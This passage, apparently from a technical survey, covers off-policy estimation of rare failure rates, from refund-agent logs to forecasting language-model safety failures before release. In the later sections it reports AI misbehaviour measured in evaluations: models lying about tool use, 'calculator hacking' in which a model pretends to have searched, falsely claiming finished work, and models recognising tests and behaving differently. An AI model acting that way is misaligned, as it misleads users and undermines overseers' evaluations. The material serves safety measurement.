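For every pair of logged records with the same action, the analyst calculates the distance between their states and notes whether only one failed. The analyst then plots how often the outcomes differ at each distance. Geostatisticians use a similar plot, called a variogram, to study how mineral deposits vary from place to place.

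Some disagreement is due to chance. If two records have failure probabilities f₁ and f₂, and their outcomes are independent, the probability that they disagree is

f₁(1 − f₁) + f₂(1 − f₂) + (f₁ − f₂)²

The first two terms come from the randomness of the outcomes, and the last comes from a real difference between the states. If every immediate refund on a disputed claim fails with probability 0.2, pairs disagree 32 per cent of the time at any distance and the plot is flat. If instead half of the refunds go to regular customers and half to strangers, with failure probabilities of 0.02 and 0.38 as before, pairs from the same group disagree about 26 per cent of the time and pairs from different groups about 38 per cent. The plot then rises if the distance separates the two groups. Fifty refunds would probably be enough to detect a difference this large, but not a small one.

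The analyst should make this plot separately for the risky actions. In the full log of 100,000 cases, only about 0.02 per cent of pairs have different outcomes, because almost all pairs are two successes. A plot of the full log would therefore look flat and close to zero even if the failure probability jumped from 0 to 1 somewhere.

A more useful version starts from each logged failure and measures what share of the records at each distance also failed. In the example where states above 0.999 fail, about two-thirds of the records 0.0005 from a failure also fail, and none more than 0.001 away do. With K = 100, the neighbours extend to at least 0.005 away, so the analyst would know that K was too large for this log.

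Gottesman and colleagues estimate something similar, the steepest slope in the data:

largest value of |difference in reward| / (distance between states)

The method takes the steepest slope among pairs near the state of interest, because the steepest slope in the whole log would usually overstate the error. It multiplies this slope by the distance to the nearest match to estimate the matching error, and repeats the calculation for the next state. These estimates help it choose between a logged transition and a fitted model.

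These error estimates are meant for environments without randomness and work badly for random failures. Suppose again that 50 immediate refunds have fraud scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 and fail with probability 0.2 whatever the score. The closest pair with different outcomes will typically have scores about 0.001 apart, which gives a slope of about 1,000, although the true slope is zero. If none of the nearby records failed, the estimated slope and error are both zero, even if a failure boundary lies just beyond those records.

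The shop can test the new agent for jumps without any logged failures. It can give the agent each logged conversation and that conversation's nearest neighbour, then compare the probabilities of an immediate refund. It can also have a language model reword the customer's messages, as Angell and colleagues did with harmful requests. These tests affect no customers and can use every conversation in the log, but they measure only how the agent's choices change. The shop needs logged failures to find out whether the consequences of those choices also change sharply, and with only a few failures the plots can show only large differences.

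## Bounds from few failures and the choice of logging policy

Even a log without failures gives an upper bound on the target policy's failure rate, as long as the importance weights have a known maximum. A few failures also give a lower bound. If the two bounds are too far apart to be useful, the shop needs new logs, and it can choose a logging policy that narrows the gap faster.

### When the log contains no failures

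Suppose n logged cases contain no failures, and let p₀ be the logging policy's failure rate. The chance of such a log is (1 − p₀)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p₀)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p₀ ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

If the true rate were higher than this, a log without failures would turn up less than one time in twenty.

To get a bound for the target policy, let w_max be the largest weight that any failure could have. The target policy's failure rate p is the average of wF under the logging policy, and wF is never more than w_max × F. Therefore p ≤ w_max × p₀, and

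p ≤ 3 × w_max / n

Suppose the refund shop's 100,000 cases had contained no failures. With a largest weight of 10, the bound is 3 × 10/100,000 = 0.0003. We can check this against the 50 immediate refunds on disputed claims. If none of them failed, the failure probability of such a refund is at most about 3/50 = 0.06, and 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.0003. (With the failure probability of 0.2 used so far, only about one log in 22,000 would contain no failures.)

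The shop must calculate w_max from the two policies, not from the weights in the log. In the earlier example with photographs, an immediate refund on a disputed claim has a weight of 5 with a photograph and 1,000 without. Most logs of 100,000 cases contain no such refund without a photograph, so the largest logged weight is usually 5. The correct bound uses 1,000 and is 0.03.

The shop can improve on 0.03 by treating the heavily weighted refunds as if the log did not cover them. The target policy makes such a refund in 0.25 per cent of cases, so these refunds add at most 0.0025 to p. All other weights are at most 5, so the remaining failures add at most 3 × 5/100,000 = 0.00015. The new bound is 0.00265, less than a tenth of the first.

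Over long interactions, the bound can rise above 1, which makes it useless because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. In the chat with 20 phrasing choices, the largest weight is about 450,000, and 100,000 cases without a failure give a bound of about 13.

The usual methods for calculating an interval don't work when the log contains no failures. A normal interval is the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors. If nothing failed, every value of wF is zero, so the estimate and its standard error are both zero and the interval runs from 0 to 0. Bootstrapping, which redraws cases from the log, gives the same result because no redrawn log can contain a failure. With 5,000 refund cases, about 61 per cent of logs have no failures, so a nominal 95 per cent interval would miss the true rate at least that often.

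### Intervals from a few weighted failures

The typical refund log has ten failures of weight 10 in 100,000 cases, which gives an estimate of 0.001. Because the weights are equal, the estimate is a rescaled count, and the shop can use an exact binomial bound. If the expected number of failures were 16.96, there would be a 5 per cent chance of seeing ten or fewer, so the upper bound on p is 16.96 × 10/100,000 = 0.0017. The corresponding lower bound is 0.00054.

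If the weights differ, the shop can use a concentration inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to fall from its expected value. For the same log, the common inequalities give very different answers:

| Method | 95 per cent upper bound on p | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.0015 | Enough failures for a bell curve |
| Exact binomial | 0.0017 | Equal weights |
| Chernoff | 0.0020 | No weight above 10 |
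| Bernstein, with estimated variance | 0.0027 | No weight above 10 |
| Hoeffding | 0.040 | No weight above 10 |

Hoeffding's inequality does badly for the same reason as the bound from the nearest-neighbour consistency proofs. It allows for a variance of 25, but failures are so rare here that the variance is about 0.01. The shop would need roughly 300 million cases for Hoeffding's margin of error to match that of the exact bound. Chernoff's inequality suits rare failures much better, and with no failures it gives the same bound as before, 3 × w_max/n.

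The analyst can also get an exact binomial bound with unequal weights by keeping each failure with probability w/w_max. Each logged case then produces a kept failure with probability p/w_max, so the number kept follows a binomial distribution. The analyst should make this random selection only once, since repeating it until the answer looks good would invalidate the bound.

In the photograph example, a typical log has ten failures of weight 5. The selection keeps each with probability 0.005, so it usually keeps none and the bound is 0.03. The normal approximation gives 0.0008, which is below the true rate of 0.001. Treating the heavily weighted refunds separately, as before, gives 0.00085 + 0.0025 = 0.0034. The margin is wide, but it allows for the failures that the log is too small to contain.

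Choi and Glynn provide a rough guide to how large a log must be before a weighted estimate is likely to be near the truth. In the notation used here, the minimum is about

(geometric mean of the weights of the target policy's failures) / p

For the chat with 20 phrasing choices, this is about 2,600/0.001, or 2.6 million cases. The result concerns sums of many random steps and is accurate only on a logarithmic scale, so the real requirement could be several times higher or lower. But a log of 100,000 chats is clearly too small, even if its normal interval looks narrow.

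### Estimating the whole distribution of outcomes

Some failures are a matter of degree, such as the amount of money lost. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, estimate the whole distribution of a trajectory's total reward, G. For any value v, they estimate the probability that G is at most v:

F̂(v) = average of w × (1 if G ≤ v, otherwise 0)

They calculate confidence intervals at several values of v and fill the gaps between them, using the fact that this probability can't fall as v rises. This gives a band that contains the whole true distribution with a chosen probability. To bound any summary of the distribution, such as its median, they find the lowest and highest values it takes among all distributions inside the band.

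For a failure that either happens or doesn't, the distribution has only one unknown, p, and F̂ is the plain importance-weighting estimate. The band can even make the bound worse, because all its points must share the permitted 5 per cent chance of error. If the shop divides that chance equally among ten points, the zero-failure bound rises from 3 × w_max/n to 5.3 × w_max/n.

The method is more useful if the shop records losses in pounds. The shop can then use the same log to estimate the probability of losing more than £50, £100 or £500, and see how quickly the probability falls as the loss grows. If no logged case lost more than £500, though, the estimated probability of such a loss is still zero.

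*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a common summary of extreme losses, is the average loss among the worst share α of cases. If a failure counts as a loss of 1 and any other outcome as 0, CVaR is the failure rate p divided by α, or 1 if p is larger than α. With p = 0.001 and α = 0.05, CVaR is 0.02, which adds no information beyond p.

In tests on a diabetes simulator, a recommendation system and a grid world, Chandak and colleagues found that bounds on CVaR and variance needed more data than bounds on the median. Bootstrapped intervals were much narrower but had no guarantee. They also extended the method to a changed environment by assuming that the distribution moves by at most a fixed amount at any point. Even an allowance of 0.01 would add ten times the refund agent's failure rate to the upper bound.

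*Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* (Huang, Leqi and colleagues, 2021) gives explicit error limits for such distributions in single-decision problems. For the refund log, the limit based on the largest weight is 0.19, and the limit based on the average squared weight is 0.021. Both are far larger than p, partly because they cover the whole distribution at once. For CVaR, the error limit is multiplied by 1/α if losses are between 0 and 1. With α = 0.001, the smaller limit becomes 21, although CVaR itself can't exceed 1.

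Their experiments estimated CVaR only for the worst half of outcomes, so they don't test rare events. On one dataset, a doubly robust version needed about a tenth as much data as plain weighting, but on another it did worse when the log was small and the outcome model was poor. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) extends the approach to long interactions.

Taufiq points out that these bounds are the same for every state, and develops prediction intervals that contain the plausible outcomes for an individual patient or customer. For a rare failure, a 95 per cent interval could contain only "no failure" every time and be right in 99.9 per cent of cases, so it would give no information about p.

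### The best logging policy for one decision

So far, every method in this section has used a fixed log. If the shop can still decide how its agent behaves while it collects data, it can design the log to estimate p more precisely.

For a single decision, the variance of the estimate depends on the logging policy through its second moment. In a given state this is

Σ π_target(a | s)² × f(s, a) / π_logging(a | s)

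where f(s, a) is the probability that action a fails and the sum is over the available actions. The logging probabilities must add up to 1, so raising one means lowering another. At the minimum, moving a little probability between two actions makes no difference. This requires π_target² × f / π_logging² to be the same for every action, and therefore

π_logging(a | s) is proportional to π_target(a | s) × √f(s, a)

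Douglas and colleagues derive this rule and illustrate it with two actions that produce the outcome of interest with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The best logging policy chooses the first action about 96 per cent of the time if the target policy chooses it 90 per cent of the time, and 25 per cent of the time if the target policy chooses it 10 per cent of the time.

For a disputed claim, the new refund agent refunds immediately half the time and otherwise takes a slower action that never fails. The best logging policy therefore always refunds immediately. With 100,000 cases, its estimate has a relative error of about 7 per cent, compared with 10 per cent in a direct trial. If the slower action failed with probability 0.001, the best logging policy would choose it about 7 per cent of the time. A shop that wrongly believed the slower action never failed would log no examples of it, so the estimate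 would omit its failures.

The rule requires the failure probabilities, which the shop is collecting data to learn. Douglas and colleagues show that if nothing is known about these probabilities, running the target policy gives the smallest worst-case error. Running the target policy is also best if it always takes the same action in a given state. When the shop has rough predictions of the probabilities, Douglas and colleagues recommend moving them towards the average across actions, because noise in the predictions increases the variance of the final estimate. This adjustment is especially important for rare failures, where a prediction may depend on two or three examples.

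The logging policy must also cover the target policy's actions. Otherwise, squared error can be lowest for a log that contains none of those actions and so always gives an estimate of zero.

### Mixing in the target policy

A simpler design needs no failure probabilities. The shop uses the target policy for a randomly chosen share e of cases and the old policy for the rest. The probability of any logged action is then

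π_logging = e × π_target + (1 − e) × π_old

If a fraction e of the logged cases comes from the target policy, the logging probability of each action is at least e × π_target, so no weight can exceed 1/e, or 10 when e = 0.1. A log of n cases is then always worth at least as much as a direct trial of e × n cases. Huang and colleagues built their logs this way, with 10 per cent from the target policy and 90 per cent from a policy that chose at random, so their results provide little evidence about logs with very large weights.

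Mixing helps most when the old policy almost never takes a dangerous action. In the photograph example, a 10 per cent mix raises the probability of an immediate refund without a photograph from 0.0005 to about 0.05, which cuts its weight from 1,000 to about 10. The relative error falls from 224 to 26 per cent. The expected number of failures in 100,000 cases rises from 10 to 19.

For a long interaction, the shop should choose one policy at the start of each case and keep it until the end. The trajectory's weight is then at most 1/e, provided the analyst divides by the mixture's probability of the whole trajectory. If the agent chose between the policies before every message, the upper bound after 20 messages would be (1/e)²⁰, or 10²⁰ with e = 0.1.

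### Searching for a logging policy

For longer interactions there is no simple formula for the best logging policy. *Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation Through Behavior Policy Search* (Hanna, Thomas and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to search for a good one as the data arrive. The method starts with the target policy and runs a batch of trajectories. It then makes the actions in each trajectory more likely, in proportion to the square of the trajectory's weighted reward, and repeats the process with the new policy. The final estimate uses all the batches, with the appropriate weights.

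In a small grid world, collecting 100 more trajectories with the resulting policy gave a mean squared error 85 per cent lower than collecting 100 with the target policy when the target was only partly trained, and 31 per cent lower when it was fully trained.

Another of their experiments tested rare events. Moving up from the starting square ended the trajectory with a reward of 50, and they varied how often the target policy moved up. The search reduced the variance substantially when the target policy rarely did so, and hardly at all when it nearly always did. This test favours the search because a single action always caused the rare event and nothing else could.

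When a failure is coded as 1 and any other outcome as 0, trajectories without a failure have a squared reward of zero and don't change the policy. With p = 0.001, a first batch of 100 trajectories contains no failures about 90 per cent of the time, so the policy may take a while to start changing.

Hanna and colleagues also acknowledge that changing the policy can't help with randomness that comes from the environment. In the refund example, failures are rare mostly because of the environment, since the shop doesn't control how many claims are disputed or how often immediate refunds on them fail. The new agent already refunds half of disputed claims immediately, so no logging policy can produce more than twice as many failures as it does.

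### Making failures common in a simulator

A simulator removes this limit because the tester can also change the environment. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* presents accelerated policy evaluation (APE), which treats the environment as an opponent. In one test, a car turned left at a junction while another car approached. APE estimated the chance of a crash from each state, gradually made the other car's moves more dangerous, and corrected for the change with importance weights. The tester must therefore be able to set the other car's behaviour and know how that car would normally behave.

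The true crash rate was 1.7 in a million. Ordinary simulation would need about 1.76 million runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one crash. With APE, crashes eventually occurred in 75 per cent of runs, and the estimate settled after about 1,000 runs.

The estimate was still imprecise. Over five repetitions, its average was about 64 per cent too high, and its standard deviation was 170 per cent of the true rate. A competing cross-entropy method produced crashes even more often but estimated a rate of practically zero. The researchers suspect that it concentrated on only some of the ways a crash could happen. The cross-entropy method still had a lower root mean squared error than APE, 1.70 in a million against 3.07 in a million, so an estimate near zero again scored better on squared error.

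*Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) considers systems whose parts can be tested separately. The method uses a small pilot to find which parts most influence the worst outcomes, then runs most of the remaining tests on those parts. This also requires new tests, and the method estimates CVaR, not a failure rate directly.

### The cost of provoking failures

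Outside a simulator, a more informative log usually contains more real failures. For the refund agent, 100,000 cases give these results:

| Logging policy | Immediate refunds of disputed claims | Expected failures | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 5% | 10 | 32% |
| 10 per cent mix | 9.5% | 19 | 23% |
| New agent | 50% | 100 | 10% |
| Best for estimating p | 100% | 200 | 7% |

Precision still depends on the number of failures, so a relative error of 10 per cent requires about 100 failures whichever policy the shop uses. The best logging policy produces those failures in 50,000 cases instead of 100,000, which saves time but doesn't reduce the harm.

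Douglas and colleagues prove that their best logging policy earns at least as much reward as the target policy while collecting data. This benefits a recommendation service, where the reward is a customer playing a song. When the outcome being measured is a failure, the same result means that the best logging policy causes at least as many failures as the target policy.

The shop can reduce this cost if it can detect failures before they do harm. For example, it could let the new agent decide a tenth of cases but hold its refunds on disputed claims until staff have investigated those claims. The shop would then learn which refunds were fraudulent without paying them. But honest customers would have to wait, and fraudsters who noticed the delay might behave differently from those the agent would face once it paid immediately.

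## Conversations and agent runs of language models

Suppose the shop replaces its refund agent with a new language model. The model is the policy, and the conversation so far is the state. But a single reply contains hundreds of small choices, and the weights depend heavily on which of these the analyst counts as the action.

### Tokens, replies, tool calls and settings

A language model writes in *tokens* (words or pieces of words), drawing each one from a distribution that depends on all the text before it. The analyst can define an action as a single token, a whole reply, a *tool call* (an instruction to another program, such as one that pays refunds) or a setting the operator chooses, such as the instructions the model receives before the chat.

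Treating a 300-token reply as one action shortens the horizon from 300 steps to one but does not change the weight. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the ratio for the reply is the product of the token ratios.

Computing the weight from the tool call alone can make it much smaller. If the old model calls the refund program on a disputed claim with probability 0.05 and the new one does so with probability 0.5, the weight is 10 regardless of how they word their replies. This method is valid if the wording around the call doesn't affect the chance of failure. It would be invalid if the new model also told customers what evidence it accepts and some of them then forged that evidence.

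The probability of a tool call is also hard to obtain, because it depends on the text the model writes first. If the old model is still available, the analyst can estimate the probability by running each model on the same conversation many times and counting the calls. With 400 runs, an estimate of a probability of 0.05 has a relative error of about 22 per cent.

The easiest case is a policy that only chooses the model's settings. Suppose the operator gives the model lenient instructions in a random 10 per cent of chats, and plans to raise this to 50 per cent. A chat with lenient instructions has a weight of 50/10, or 5, because the same model writes the text under both rules and the probabilities of the wording cancel exactly. However, the logs can then evaluate only a new rule for choosing between existing settings, not a new model.

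### How token weights grow

Suppose two models are very similar. For each token in the old model's replies, the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability to the old model's is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.2, independently of the other tokens. The new model's probability is then within roughly 20 per cent of the old model's for about two-thirds of tokens. The mean of the logarithm is −0.2²/2 = −0.02, because the ratios must average 1 under the logging policy.

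Over 300 tokens, the means add up to −6 and the variances to 300 × 0.04 = 12. If the logarithm of a weight is normal with mean μ and variance v, the average squared weight is e^(2μ + 2v). Here that is

e^(−12 + 24) = e^12 ≈ 163,000

If the wording has no effect on failures, this is also W, the average weight of the new model's failures. The logs are then worth very little unless replies are short:

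| Tokens in the reply | Average squared weight | New replies that 100,000 logged ones are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.3 | 30,000 |
| 100 | 55 | 1,800 |
| 300 | 163,000 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2 × 10¹⁷ | practically none |

For 300-token replies, the median weight is e^(−6), or 0.0025, and about one reply in 3,800 holds half of the total weight. If ten logged replies failed, there is a 0.3 per cent chance that any of them is one of these high-weight replies, so the estimate would almost always be far too low.

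Real tokens are less uniform, and the models may agree almost perfectly on most of them and disagree sharply on a few. But as long as the logarithm of the whole weight is roughly normal, the loss of precision depends only on its total variance. Twelve tokens whose log ratios have a standard deviation of 1 reduce precision as much as 300 with a standard deviation of 0.2.

### Reweighted replies in practice

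Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tested reply weights on real text in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. They used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, and five policies, one deliberately unhelpful. GPT-5 gave each reply a reference score, and a cheaper model acted as a routine judge.

To calculate the weights, they fed each logged reply to the models and read off the probability of every token, a technique called *teacher forcing*. One of the five policies was a clone of the logging policy, so every weight should have been 1 and the effective sample size should have been 100 per cent of the log. It was only 26 per cent, because the computed probabilities were too unreliable to show that the two policies were identical.

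For the other policies, the effective sample size began below 1 per cent. Landesberg and Narayan raised it above 80 per cent by smoothing the weights, but the weighted estimates still ranked two policies correctly only 47 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. The refund logs had the same problem. Their effective sample size was 96 per cent, but they contained only ten failures.

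They attribute this to thin coverage, meaning that too few logged replies resemble what the new policy would write. To measure coverage, they define a region of typical replies that contains 90 per cent of what the new policy would write, then calculate the share of logged replies that fall inside it. For policies that really differed, the share was between 19 and 49 per cent. They advise against relying on the logs when it is below 70 per cent.

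They also derive a lower limit on the standard error of a weighted estimate. Let α be the target policy's probability of entering some region, β the logging policy's, and σ the smallest standard deviation of the outcome there. Leaving out a factor for differences between the policies inside the region, the limit is

σ × α / √(β × n)

For immediate refunds on disputed claims, α is 0.005, β is 0.0005 and σ is 0.4. With 100,000 cases the limit is 0.00028, or 28 per cent of p. A doubly robust estimator with a perfect outcome model achieved the same figure. Clipping can produce a smaller standard error, but only by adding bias.

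Landesberg and Narayan got much better results by having each policy write new replies to the same prompts. The cheap judge scored these replies, and a small sample of reference scores was used to correct the judge's errors. This method ranked pairs of policies correctly 94 per cent of the time on average, and adding the logged replies through a doubly robust estimator did not improve that accuracy. A separate check on each policy showed that the corrected scores were 0.31 too high for the unhelpful policy, so Landesberg and Narayan refused to report an absolute score for it.

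These results concern average quality. The setting with the fewest reference scores had them for 5 per cent of the prompts, or about 248. A sample of that size has a 78 per cent chance of containing no examples of a one-in-a-thousand failure, so a correction that works for the average could still give a badly wrong estimate of the failure rate.

### Reweighted settings in a health coach

In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) kept the language model fixed and evaluated rules for choosing its settings. Each action combined a tool (web search, code, email or none) with a concise or detailed style. Seven students had 350 exchanges with the coach and rated 280 of them.

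The logs did not contain propensities, so Ozolcer and Bae estimated them with a fitted model. They clipped weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29 per cent of the weights. A rule that always used a tool had an estimated total reward of 0.304, against 0.044 for a rule that never did, but the confidence intervals overlapped. For users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, however, tools lowered both estimated satisfaction and the estimated objective score.

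This evaluation used logs alone, which was possible because the weights were small. It measures average reward, and the log is far too small for estimating the rate of a rare failure. Even if the largest possible weight were 50 and the exchanges were independent, 280 exchanges without a failure would give an upper bound on the failure rate of 3 × 50/280, or 54 per cent.

### Running the new model on logged conversations

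If the shop has access to the new model, it doesn't need to weight old replies. It can cut off a logged conversation after one of the customer's messages and have the new model write the next reply, which gets a weight of 1. The new replies never reach a customer, so failures do no harm.

The logged outcome belongs to the old reply, so the new reply needs its own label. A human reviewer or another model can supply it when the failure is visible in the text, such as when the reply discloses a stranger's address. But re-running can't show whether a refund would have gone to a fraudster, because nobody paid it. The shop would learn very precisely that the new agent immediately refunds half of disputed claims. It would still have to estimate how often these refunds fail from the 50 such refunds in its logs, with a relative error of about 28 per cent.

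The conversations also contain the old model's earlier replies. Re-running estimates

Σ (probability of context s under the old model) × (probability that the new model's reply to s fails)

while the failure rate in use depends on the contexts the new model would create. Suppose the final reply in a chat can fail only if the agent made a careless promise in one of its first two messages, and then fails with probability 0.01. The old model makes such a promise in 2 per cent of messages and the new one in 20 per cent. About 4 per cent of logged chats contain a promise, compared with 36 per cent of the new model's chats. Re-running the last reply gives a failure rate of 0.0004, when the true rate is 0.0036.

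Continuing the conversation for several turns would fix this, but the shop would need to simulate the customers. If the simulated customers were more patient or honest than real ones, the new model would look safer than it is.

Re-running one reply also gives a failure rate per reply, not per conversation. If each of ten replies in a conversation has a failure rate of 0.0001, the conversation's failure rate is about 0.001 when the failures are independent, and as low as 0.0001 when they always occur together.

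### OpenAI's forecasts and what happened

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this method on OpenAI's models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They replayed ChatGPT conversations from users who had allowed such use, regenerated one reply in each with the model due for release, and used automated graders to count failures in 20 categories. After the release, they ran the same graders on real conversations. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series.

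For GPT-5.4, they replayed conversations from GPT-5.2. They registered forecasts before the release and revised them afterwards, when they had improved the simulation but not yet looked at the outcomes. These are some of the results, in failures per 100,000 replies:

| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
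| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the forecasts for three models. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. That forecast was 21 times too low.

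The old model's failure rate was a surprisingly strong baseline. The forecasts beat it in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse. They beat it in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Those categories matter most to someone deciding whether to release a model, but that person doesn't know in advance which they are.

Williams and colleagues also compared the forecasts with tests on difficult prompts, chosen because earlier models had failed on them. OpenAI warns in its documentation for GPT-5.4 that error rates on these prompts do not represent average traffic. GPT-5.4 failed on 6.7 per cent of the difficult prompts about sexual content, about 60 times its rate in real use. Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which a category's failure rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replaying conversations predicted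 the direction of change in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts in 7.

Logged conversations also have an advantage over artificial tests because a model can often recognise a test and may then behave differently. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour, it labelled about 5 per cent of both real and replayed conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9 per cent of the traditional tests.

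### Where the forecast errors came from

Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release to separate the sources of error. The model and the mix of conversations are the same as in the real release, so any difference between these results and GPT-5.4's real failure rates must come from the simulation. They then compared these results with GPT-5.4's results on GPT-5.2's conversations. The two runs differ only in their contexts.

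Most of the large errors came from the simulation, for example because the replayed model ran on different software from the public one. Without that problem, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The old model's contexts therefore caused less error than in the example with careless promises. But the models were successive versions of one product, and Williams and colleagues caution that their results do not show robustness to a sudden change in a model's capabilities.

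The contexts also change while one model is in use. In the median category, the failure rate varied more within a single release than between adjacent releases, although OpenAI's changes to the model's instructions may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the most recent conversations, which may be more representative, but this leaves fewer conversations in which to find rare failures.

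The forecast and the observed failure rate could agree and both be wrong, because the same grader labelled both. Both would omit any type of failure that the grader always misses, and false positives would inflate both.

OpenAI says that the method, as tested, cannot measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. The forecast for extremism, 1.3 per 100,000, would mean only two or three flagged replies in a sample of 200,000.

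### Replaying public conversations

Researchers outside an AI lab rarely have access to its logs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) instead used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. They regenerated the last reply in about 100,000 conversations with each of five OpenAI models and compared the failure rates with those in private data.

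Ninety-five per cent of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a failure that happens once in a thousand replies from one that happens once in a million, but not for much finer comparisons. For six categories of failure connected with tools and longer tasks, such as falsely claiming to have finished the work, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the other categories. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had two or fewer user messages, so they contain little of the work in which such failures occur.

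GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at a rate similar to that in real use, even though the conversations predate the model by more than a year. Reweighting the old replies could not have detected this behaviour, because none of them contained it.

### Agents that use tools

An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each result affects what it does next. Replaying such a run is difficult because the files and websites it used have since changed. Running an untested agent on live systems could also cause the failures the test is meant to predict.

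Williams and colleagues used a second language model to simulate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to GPT-5.4. The simulator had access to the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool results and read-only versions of network services. They then gave a third model one real and one simulated continuation and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5 per cent when it had all of them. Random guessing would give 50 per cent.

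This test barely measures how well the imitator reproduces rare events. If the imitator reproduced ordinary results perfectly but never produced a dangerous error that occurs in one run in a thousand, the figure would change by at most 0.1 percentage points. Simulated and real failure rates for GPT-5.4 were also similar, which is better evidence, but only for failures common enough to be counted.

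*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) simulates the whole environment with a model learned from logs. A diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise in stages, produces the next thing the agent observes, such as a web page. The new agent responds, and the two alternate until the task ends. Another network predicts the rewards, and the estimate is their average over many simulated runs. Liu and colleagues report that the method ranks agents accurately, but they do not estimate rare-failure rates.

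The method could bias such an estimate because it steers each observation towards ones that tend to be followed, in the logs, by actions the new agent would also choose. In reality, the next observation depends only on what has already happened. Suppose a customer gives answer A or answer B with equal probability. After A, both agents always send the same reply. After B, both choose evenly among ten replies. The agents behave identically, so no correction is necessary. But at full strength the steering gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 0.1, so B appears in only 9 per cent of simulated runs. If failures follow only B, the estimate is less than a fifth of the true rate. The analyst can avoid this by turning off the steering of observations.

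### Labels that exist only for old replies

Human ratings are expensive, so a team may have them for the old model's replies but not for the new one's. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, combine the two kinds of data. Language models score the new replies, and the errors that the same scorers made on the old replies provide a correction:

estimate = average score of the new replies + Σ wᵢ × (human rating of old reply i − its automatic score)

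The method converts replies into embeddings and weights the old replies so that they resemble the new ones as closely as possible, measured by the total distance needed to move one set onto the other. It doesn't calculate the weights from probabilities, so it also works when the analyst can't see those probabilities.

Without further smoothing, this is nearest-neighbour matching with K = 1. The weights can take any values that sum to 1, so the total distance is smallest when each new reply is assigned to its closest old one. The weight wᵢ is the share of new replies whose nearest neighbour is old reply i. The correction is therefore reliable only if replies with similar embeddings have similar scoring errors, which is doubtful for failures that depend on a single digit or the word "not".

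In a simulation with 1,000 labelled and 2,000 unlabelled records, Xiang and colleagues found that the method had a lower average error than importance weighting or doubly robust estimation. They were again estimating an average rating. If a failure occurs in one in a thousand of the old policy's replies and the automatic scorers always miss it, 37 per cent of labelled sets of 1,000 replies will contain no example of it and so provide no correction. If a set contains one example, and that example is the nearest neighbour of five of the new policy's 2,000 replies, the correction adds 0.0025 to the estimated failure rate, whether or not those five replies failed.

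### Very small probabilities

A model that answers hundreds of millions of requests can fail hundreds of times even if its failure rate is one in a million. Replaying conversations won't measure rates this low, because a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a million of them.

Williams and colleagues suggest replaying risky contexts more often and correcting for this afterwards. If a failure is possible only in disputed claims, which are 1 per cent of conversations, the shop could run the new model 100 times on each of 1,000 disputed claims instead of once on each of 100,000 conversations. Both take 100,000 runs, but the first produces 100 times as many failures on average. The analyst has to know which contexts are risky, and will miss any failures in the contexts left out.

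Another option is importance weighting, as in rare-event simulation. The analyst samples replies from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then reweights them to match the real model. If the altered version fails one time in ten and the real one fails one time in a million, 1,000 replies contain about 100 failures. In the ideal case, where all the failures have equal weight, the relative error is about 10 per cent. Direct sampling would need 100 million replies for the same precision.

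Angell and colleagues obtained their estimates for harmful requests this way. The product of token ratios can help here because the analyst chooses the sampling model and can keep it close to the real model except where a failure begins. The sampling model must still be able to produce every failure that the real model can.

A third approach uses the model's internal states. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* considers a simple kind of event, in which a random input makes a chosen token the model's top prediction, with a probability between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. The paper's method, called *splitting*, breaks this probability into a product of larger ones. It keeps the internal states closest to the event, makes altered copies of them, and repeats with a stricter threshold each time. For example, nine stages that each keep a tenth of the states would reach a probability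 of 10⁻⁹.

The method needs the model's internal states, and its altered copies follow a fitted distribution that may differ from the real one. The tests used models with one, two and four layers, far smaller than those in public use. They also covered only a single predicted token, not a failure that unfolds over a conversation.

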